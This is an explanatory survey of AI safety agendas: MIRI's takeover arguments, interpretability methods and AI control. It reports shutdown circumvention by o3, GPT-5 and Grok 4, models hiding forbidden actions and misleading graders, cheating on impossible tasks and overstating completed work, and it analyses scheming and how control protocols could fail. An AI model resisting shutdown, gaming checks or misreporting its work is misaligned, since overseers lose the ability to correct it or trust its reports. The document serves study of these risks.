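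Today's models are the best evidence on the other side, since they often apply what they have learned sensibly in new situations. Thorstad's example is that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad uses this evidence against a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function, or scoring rule, that fits the training data. For every rule that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is then an equally likely rule that swaps shutdown's score with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. A patient agent with the swapped rule avoids shutdown. The more such states there are, the more swapped rules there are, and the less likely shutdown becomes. The counting is correct, but the assumption doesn't fit how networks learn.

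MIRI's own argument doesn't depend on that assumption. An AI can know the right answer to an ethics test without caring about it, and both a well-meaning AI and a hostile one waiting for its chance would behave well under observation. This makes good behaviour weaker evidence than it looks, but it isn't a reason to think the AI's goals are bad. For that, the argument relies on the analogy with evolution, which is open to dispute. Byrnes points out that evolution designed drives that then shaped what people want, while programmers may get to design the drives directly.

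The last premise is that an indifferent superintelligence could kill everyone and would have reason to, because it could use the resources people live on and people could build a rival. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, since even a party better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this fails once the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, as it did for horses when cars arrived. MIRI also grants that an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than people would not invent things 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but expects it to plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

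### The first critical try

Engineers usually make things reliable by letting them fail and fixing what broke. MIRI thinks this stops working at the "first critical try", when an AI first has a real chance to take over. Good behaviour before then shows little about what the AI would do with that chance. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power from how they play a board game when they know they are being watched. A good enough theory might connect how an AI behaves in training with how it would behave in power, but fully testing the theory would require giving the AI that power.

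Carlsmith's answer is to try to make sure that no AI is ever in a position to take over. Other AIs and better defences would hold each new system in check, and people could still correct its failures. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by pointing to "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off, such as poorly secured computer chips. Weaker AIs can use up the opportunities they are able to exploit, but a far more capable AI would find new ones. Byrnes thinks three or five intermediate generations wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

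This reply depends on correctly estimating how large the steps are. If AI improves smoothly, there may still be a first system that could take over, but developers will have practised on one only slightly weaker. Alignment also may not have to be perfect on that first try. Byrnes thinks an AI that set up a long period of human reflection and then deferred to the result could be good enough, while Yudkowsky seems to think a narrower range of AIs would qualify.

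### Unknown form or brain-like form

People who hold this picture disagree about what kind of AI to expect. Some believe that nobody can know, so the safest results are those that apply to agents in general. Gillen's team takes this approach. That view still allows for language models to lead to such a system. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that GPT-4 had led some MIRI staff to think it more plausible that a world-destroying AI needs few or no further algorithmic advances. A system could therefore behave very differently from today's and still have much the same architecture.

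Byrnes thinks the form of advanced AI is predictable. He expects "brain-like AGI", which would use the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain, rather than a language model. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, appears to be one fairly uniform learning system, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. Yet people used brains of this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the design works, so at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

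Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0–30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. The AI would probably become superintelligent before it reached customers. Alignment researchers would therefore have to finish their work while the technology still looked irrelevant, though they could study brains in the meantime. He thinks AGI is probably 5–25 years away.

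This AI would also be harder to align. A language model first learns to predict human text and then produces what it predicts, so it picks up decent human habits along with its skills. A brain-like AI would learn facts from watching people without coming to want what they want. Its desires would come from a reward function that programmers write, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to put in it.

A brain-like AI would also keep learning while it ran. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building a company. A slightly weaker supervisor couldn't judge even one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned, and that learning might shift the supervisor's own goals. DeepMind's plan treats goal drift as a risk to deal with later, but goal drift would be a normal part of how a brain-like AI operates.

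Much of this is informed guesswork, as Byrnes often says. One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes grants that inventors rarely overlook anything so profitable, but notes that they took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that language models may find the method themselves, as part of a gradual speed-up in AI research. In 2025, Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library. He added that it would hardly matter if he was wrong, because his concern is what happens once the method exists.

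A new paradigm could also resemble today's AI more than Byrnes expects. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI would share with today's chatbots. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so some research on current models would still apply to it.

### If language models scale all the way

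The negation test affects some of this work more than the rest. Byrnes's project of writing a reward function for a brain-like AI would lose much of its value if superintelligence turned out to be a scaled-up language model, because reward has so far only adjusted what such models learned by imitation. In a partly made-up example of his, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1%, and all later training raises it to 30%, so prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement.

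His warning would still partly apply. Developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards success by any means, including cheating. Such training would probably shape a superintelligent language model much more than it shapes today's models, and human text would shape it less, so imitation would provide less protection.

The shutdown theorems hold for any agent that meets their conditions, however it is built. Whether language models meet them is an empirical question. Thorstad reviews a 2026 experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to their being shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Instructing them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5,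 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Two DeepMind researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt also explained how to comply. Behaviour that depends this much on wording looks more like confusion about instructions than a settled preference for staying on. But the models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so the result is little evidence of how a far more capable agent with a long project to finish would behave.

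The argument about the first critical try holds up best, because it depends on what an AI could do and hardly at all on how it works inside. General theory about agents would also hold up if language models become more like ideal agents as they improve. Running out of time is a bigger threat to this work than being wrong about the paradigm. Gillen writes that agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, which he thinks is also true of most AI safety work.

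### Why MIRI turned to halting development

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the newer programme had largely failed.

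In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least an "off switch". The off switch would require tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites so that governments could stop that work.

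In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive. The median was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. *The Problem* says that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. If both estimates are roughly right, no plausible increase in research effort would solve alignment in time, and the remaining option is to delay AGI. In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, explaining that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

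Lack of time can't fully explain why MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations, because a halt to AI development is only useful if someone uses the time to do the research. When a reader raised this, MIRI replied that its leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations in particular to continue with it. Soares and Yudkowsky go further, believing that people should first enhance their own intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should do more technical work in support of regulation.

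Whether the off switch could work also depends on how much hardware dangerous AI will need. It could work if dangerous AI needs large data centres that governments can find. But if Byrnes is right about the graphics card, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and he expects monitoring data centres to help only slightly.

In 2026 several former members of MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, joined Gillen at Resolution, a nonprofit with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution hopes that AI can do much of the research and that theory will help people identify which of the automated work is promising. If this succeeds, work that MIRI expected to take generations might take much less time. Gillen is unsure how much AI will help, and still thinks delaying superintelligence is generally a higher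 priority than technical safety research.

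## Interpretability: enough time to look inside

If MIRI is right that a hostile AI would behave well until it had a real chance to take over, nobody can learn a model's goals just by watching its behavior. Interpretability researchers hope to identify those goals by examining the network's internals. They have to learn how to do this before anyone builds a dangerous system, so this agenda depends on timing more explicitly than the others do.

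### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer as the model computes what to write next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to activity in a brain. In early image-recognition networks, researchers found single neurons with a clear meaning, such as one that responded to cars and relied on others that responded to wheels. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

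A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ at one layer. An encoder converts $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, none of them negative. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1, and a decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant $b$:

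$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance penalises a poor copy. The sum penalises every feature in use, so only a few are active on any one piece of text. Researchers hope that the accurate description with the smallest sum will use the same concepts as the network. However, the penalty on features also distorts the result. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 1, the total is smallest at a strength of 1.5, so the autoencoder understates the feature by a quarter. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposed a design that reduces this kind of bias.

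Features are unlabeled when they are first found. People, or another AI, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by turning the feature up. When Anthropic did this to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

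A list of features also doesn't show how the model uses them. To learn that, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with the "capital" feature to lead to "Austin".

### Three reasons to look inside

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, compiled 20 theories of change for the field. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed most of them, arguing mainly that other methods would probably do each job better. The same autoencoder could be useful under several of these theories, though they assume quite different futures.

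The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network, explaining its parts and how they produce its behaviour. This probably takes many years of basic science, which must be finished before dangerous systems exist. Those systems must resemble the networks researchers have studied, and they must not change so much while running that the explanation goes out of date. Their computation must also break down into parts that a person, or a trusted AI, can understand.

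An audit has the narrower purpose of catching a deceptive model before release. The tools have to be ready by the time the first model that could do serious harm arrives, and the developer has to be willing to wait for the result. The architecture matters less, because auditors can retrain their tools on each new model as long as they have access to its activations. But deception has to leave a trace that auditors can recognise and that the model has not learned to hide.

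Other researchers use interpretability to debug existing models. This work needs no extra time, applies to whatever architecture developers currently use, and requires only that some useful information in the network be readable. As preparation for more dangerous AI, though, it assumes that the faults in today's models resemble the ones that will matter later.

### Amodei's race

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence." Amodei wanted a test, like a medical scan, that would reliably reveal lying, power-seeking and other problems even in very advanced models. Asking a model about its intentions would not work, because a deceptive model would lie. He bet strongly that such a test would exist within 5–10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026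 or 2027.

If those dates are right, interpretability could be ready three or more years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field. He also wanted export controls on computer chips to give democracies a lead, part of which they could use to wait for interpretability. He thought a lead of one or two years could decide whether the scan was ready in time. That lead would be enough only if powerful AI came somewhat later than his earliest date or the scan came sooner than he expected.

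He thought partial progress in the race would still be useful, since each advance makes it easier to find some problems. Anthropic's target for 2027 was to "reliably detect most model problems". The company had already run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew that the model had a flaw.

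### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can easily fake what it says, but faking its thoughts seems much harder. In 2025 he argued that this reasoning holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Behavioural tests are unreliable, but the tools for looking inside a network also miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much. Networks seem to contain many messy special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a network would be enough. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its thoughts so that the tools can't read them.

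Later that year, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect checks. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check misses half. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 5%. That is a useful improvement, but far short of the 99.9% success rate that Nanda suggested as a rough meaning of "highly reliable". The gain is smaller if models that fool one check also tend to fool the other.

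His one exception was that AI systems might do an enormous amount of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and he didn't feel able to predict what they would find.

### DeepMind's test of autoencoders

By then Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

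They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. To test how well the probes generalised, they used another 3,850 prompts that came from different sources and used different tricks.

The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used around 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite.

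Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, meaning it ranked about one more pair in twenty wrongly. On familiar prompts the drop was only 0.0018, so a test without unfamiliar prompts would have missed the problem. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the larger drop to 0.039.

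The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. It had a feature for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this, which probably helped the linear probe too. "Harmful intent" may also be a poor test, because it depends on the labeller's judgement and may not correspond to a few simple concepts. One task and one small model are limited evidence, but other results point the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods matched autoencoders on a range of similar tasks, including spotting bad data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

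### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without learning what a given level of accuracy was useful for. It now wanted to measure progress on tasks that stand in for a problem with future AI, and to try the simplest method first.

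Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical option. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being in a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood little of what was happening inside the model, and autoencoder features worked no better than the single direction.

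The team changed direction partly because their picture of the future had changed. They were uncertain when AGI would arrive, but thought 2–5 years likely enough to favour work that would be useful within that time. They also had reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. Models had also become harder to reverse-engineer, since they now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps. And the team thought research with frequent feedback makes faster progress, even if AGI is 20 years away.

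The strongest criticism is that this standard would have ruled out much of the best science. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and having to consider only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that people who think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk should work on them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if interpretability has to beat methods that never look inside a model, researchers will drop the work that produces understanding in favor of whatever performs best.

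This criticism has some force, but research aimed at understanding can also go wrong, as DeepMind's team found when it spent a year on a score that nobody could interpret. The team doesn't rule out the ambitious approach but wants to judge it by what it makes possible. That seems fair for a method that its supporters say is ready to use, but less fair for an early-stage theory.

### Where the methods stand in late 2026

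*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions account for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

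Anthropic has used this method in audits before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated only the prompts. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions forbade and added a line of code indicating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it intended to mislead a grader, although it had not written this anywhere.

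The method also picks up signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports such signs 26% of the time on one set of coding problems and under 1% of the time in real conversations. Nobody can check this against what the model believed, but the signs became rarer when the team made test scenarios more realistic, as they should if the method works. The method's descriptions often get details wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes, especially ones that recur, and confirm important findings by other means. The method is useful in an audit for finding possible problems, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

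*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic much like DeepMind's. The team's main aim had been to fully understand how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

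Meanwhile, the ambitious programme has a new advocate in Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped to produce. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape found in both. When he retrained the network with modern design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

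Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. If this is right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of approximating them with an autoencoder, and DeepMind's negative results may reflect a flaw in autoencoders more than in the goal of understanding a model's internals. OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

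Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford told *MIT Technology Review* that the account was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much easier than knowing how millions of neurons together produce a decision.

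### If time is short or the architecture changes

Full reverse engineering does worst on the negation test. If dangerous AI is two to five years away, people are unlikely to finish the work in time, and a partial theory of neural networks may not help anyone decide whether a model is safe. AI systems might finish the work instead, which is the exception Nanda makes. The plan would then need a window long enough for that work, and someone would have to check the AI's explanations.

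A new architecture would also make interpretability harder. Byrnes's brain-like AI would keep learning as it ran, so researchers would have to keep revising any explanation of it. If future systems are still ordinary neural networks, some of what researchers have learned should carry over, since Cammarata reports similar patterns in image and language models. If a network's internal representations don't divide into parts that researchers can understand, full reverse engineering may be impossible, but a probe could still work. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests even though nobody knew how the model represented harm.

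An audit is still partly useful when its assumptions fail, because even an unreliable tool can find evidence of deception that leads a developer to stop a release. But a clean result can be dangerous if the model has learned to hide its reasoning, or if capabilities have jumped and auditors have practised only on much weaker models. A developer who trusts that result may release a model they would have held back after more cautious testing.

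Of the uses of interpretability, debugging is the one whose value changes least if timelines change. Its value depends more on how much models leave out of their written reasoning. DeepMind's team found out why a model had resisted shutdown without examining its internals, by reading its reasoning and rewording the prompt. If models always wrote down everything relevant, interpretability would add little to such investigations. Debugging also does less for long-term safety if today's faults will disappear on their own or companies would fix them anyway. Test awareness probably won't disappear, because a more capable model should be better at recognising a test.

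## Control: a period of useful AI that cannot yet be trusted

Developers may build a dangerous AI before anyone knows how to make it trustworthy or read its goals from its internals. Control is a strategy for using such an AI anyway. The developer assumes the AI may be scheming and restricts it so that it would fail to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris posted in January 2024, compares controlling AI to how companies deal with spies. A large company can't be sure that every employee is loyal, so it sets up its security to limit what a disloyal one could do. With similar limits on AI, a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both alignment and control have failed.

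Control is attractive mainly because it depends on what an AI can do, which is easier to test than its goals. If human experts with plenty of time, AI assistance and repeated attempts can't find a way for the AI to do serious harm, the AI probably can't either, provided it is no better than they are at finding one. Redwood Research doesn't expect such tests to be very precise. If the tests indicated that the risk from a scheming AI was below 1%, the true figure would probably be more like 5–20%, because the testers could have missed something. With a one in four chance that the AI was scheming, the overall risk would be between about 1% and 5%. That may be far lower than the risk without precautions, but it is still high when everyone's lives are at stake.

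### The AI that control is meant for

Redwood Research describes three thresholds. An AI is very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. It is transformatively useful if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AI, probably by making research and some other work much faster, perhaps by a factor of 30. It is uncontrollable if no practical precautions would keep it under control. Control is worthwhile if AI passes the first two thresholds well before the third.

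The first two thresholds probably come close together, because they require much the same skills. An AI that can plan complicated projects, write software and understand its own situation can do valuable research, and could also survive and gain influence on its own. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected the third threshold to come later, because they thought an AI would struggle to evade careful precautions unless it was far beyond human experts in one of a few fields, mainly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. They thought an AI that far ahead in everything would have become useful much earlier, and that an AI was unlikely to be that far ahead in only one of these fields, because language models had so far had roughly the same balance of strengths as people.

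They admitted that this last point rested on few examples, and they were writing when GPT-4 was a leading model. Claude and other models have since attacked real computer systems, so it is now easier to imagine an AI that is an ordinary researcher but an extraordinary hacker.

Control also needs a weaker AI that the developer can trust, because people can't watch everything themselves. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were confident that GPT-4 wasn't scheming, and said they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developers. If the strongest AI is too far ahead of the trusted one, the trusted one is little help, so a sudden jump in capabilities would be nearly as bad for control as for scalable oversight. A new architecture might matter less, since control treats the AI as a black box, but it would matter if it let AI systems reason at length, or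 communicate with one another, in a form nobody can read. Redwood Research considers this one of the main ways early useful AI could turn out to be uncontrollable.

If the AI turns out not to be scheming, the precautions will have been a kind of insurance. Redwood Research guessed that they would take about 10% of a company's resources once AI had doubled its speed.

### How long the window has to be

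Suppose that a research programme would take $R$ months without AI, that AI speeds it up by a factor of $k$, and that people first need $s$ months to set up their precautions. The total time is

$$T = s + \frac{R}{k}$$

In Redwood Research's example, a research programme would take 30 years without AI, and people need three months to set it up however fast the AI is. An AI that speeds up research 30 times finishes the work in a year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times finishes in less than four days, but the total falls only to just over three months, about a fifth as long, and the AI may be much more dangerous. This is a good reason to stop at the first AI that is useful enough.

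However, Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the window could well last only six months or a year if companies developed AI as fast as possible. In the example, a one-year window leaves nine months for research, which requires a 40-fold speed-up. A six-month window leaves three months, which requires a 120-fold speed-up. An AI that speeds up research 30-fold would therefore not finish in time unless companies slowed down. Redwood Research expected the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of the others, and hoped they would use that lead to delay building uncontrollable AI. The 30 years of research is only illustrative, but with any similar figure the plan depends as much on developers' choices as on what the AI can do.

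The control agenda assumes that early transformative AI will be roughly human-level, that it may scheme, that its developer will take precautions, and that the period before it can be trusted will last long enough to yield safety research.

Redwood Research also counts it as a success if a developer catches an AI attempting something catastrophic, because the evidence would make a shutdown much more likely. This assumes that people would respond to the evidence. One commenter worried that control, by preventing small disasters, would also prevent the alarm they might have caused. Shlegeris replied that the same is true of alignment research, and that control at least gives people a chance to catch the AI in the act.

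### Wentworth's two stages

In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that control deals with only a small part of the danger. He simplified the future into two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless someone first solves some hard alignment problems. Nobody knows how to solve them, so the hope behind control is that the early AI will. But an early AI that never schemes could still cause that catastrophe by getting the solutions wrong.

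In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks the early AI how to align superintelligence. The AI returns "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Wentworth compares this to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails, which look nothing like real chicks, though a person who had never seen one wouldn't know. The team can't check the proposal against a real superintelligence, because building one is the risk they are trying to avoid. They accept the proposal, the company goes ahead, and nobody discovers the mistake until it is too late.

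Wentworth doesn't think the obvious checks would prevent this. The team could ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, but arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than a real solution. They could examine the AI and correctly conclude that it wasn't scheming, but its proposal could still be wrong. The company might also implement a good solution incorrectly, or never ask for one.

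Adding more stages repeats the same problem, because people would have to get the first AI to make a second one that is safe and also able and willing to solve the next problem, and so on up to superintelligence. Wentworth also doubts that the lessons of control will carry over to superintelligence, and notes that control researchers mostly don't expect them to. He has heard many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2–20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for early scheming, but thinks most of the risk comes later.

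This argument shows that even successful control has limited value if superintelligence is very dangerous by default and its alignment is very hard to check. Someone who expects ordinary methods to work reasonably well on superintelligence would attribute a larger share of the danger to the first stage.

### What Shlegeris and Greenblatt replied

Shlegeris thought this was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but a very unconvincing reason to give it less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. It seems useful to stop early AI from escaping or sabotaging research, whatever comes afterwards. He also thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI were producing some of it on purpose. He never claimed that control was a complete plan. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but considers getting it out of a non-scheming AI a separate problem.

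This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but it doesn't establish the 20% figure, and Shlegeris said he hadn't justified a number in detail. The right share depends not only on where most of the danger lies but also on how much a given amount of work would reduce the danger at each stage.

Another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that companies would use controlled AI to speed up the development of superintelligence at least as much as they used it for alignment, so superintelligence would still arrive before alignment was solved unless there was also some kind of pause. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he accepted that it might still be correct. Redwood Research had already urged companies to hold off on building superintelligence for as long as weaker AI could solve the critical problems.

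Replying to the researcher Jake Mendel, Greenblatt argued that people only need to use the early AI, while keeping it under control, to produce trustworthy AI that can replace all human safety researchers but is still short of superintelligence. They can then hand the remaining problems over to that AI, so the early AI doesn't have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. He didn't think this would necessarily take entirely new research agendas. Mendel agreed that this was a much easier task, but was still nervous about trusting any AI enough to stop monitoring it.

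About eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had never answered Shlegeris. He thought Shlegeris hadn't really argued against the core of the critique, and acknowledged that he hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's main premise either. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth was fine with leaving this crux undebated because he doesn't think every debate is worth having.

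Wentworth gave some of his reasons in the original discussion. Shlegeris had said that Wentworth's position seemed to require that huge numbers of scheming AIs as clever as John von Neumann wouldn't matter. Wentworth replied that this situation might never come about. The critical AI might arrive before there were huge numbers of such systems, reading its written reasoning might still be enough to catch it, or the AIs might fail to cooperate with one another. Evidence could bear on each of these claims about how AI will arrive.

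Greenblatt has since estimated that perhaps a third of the risk comes from scheming AI that appears before human researchers are obsolete, and two thirds from what comes later. He therefore partly agrees with Wentworth about where the danger lies. But he thinks the later risk is significantly harder to work on, so he doesn't divide effort in the same proportions.

### Research that is hard to check

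Wentworth's worry about slop would remain even if he and Shlegeris settled the crux of their disagreement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), develops this worry in detail. It assumes for the sake of argument that the AI doing the research isn't scheming.

One proposal is for each generation of AI to help people estimate how likely the next one is to be safe. Two parts of this are especially hard to check. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge how much they can learn from substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to combine many results whose errors may be related. Suppose that ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly finding a scheming AI safe. If their errors are independent, all ten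 will be wrong about six times in a million. If they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study reassuring, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 5%, even if each study was carried out correctly.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Later work usually exposes such errors before they do too much harm, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be a misaligned AI already in use.

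Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human errors. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one AI will share blind spots and produce far more work than anyone can read carefully. Eventually, people may be unable to follow the AI's arguments.

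Current models already show some of this behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Since the tasks were impossible, these figures don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary research. But in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt describes similar faults in models he used for his own work. They oversold what they had done, left out problems and stopped early, mostly on large tasks or ones that a program can't easily check. Greenblatt is one of the main advocates of control, and he has seen something close to the failure Wentworth described, which models needn't be scheming to produce.

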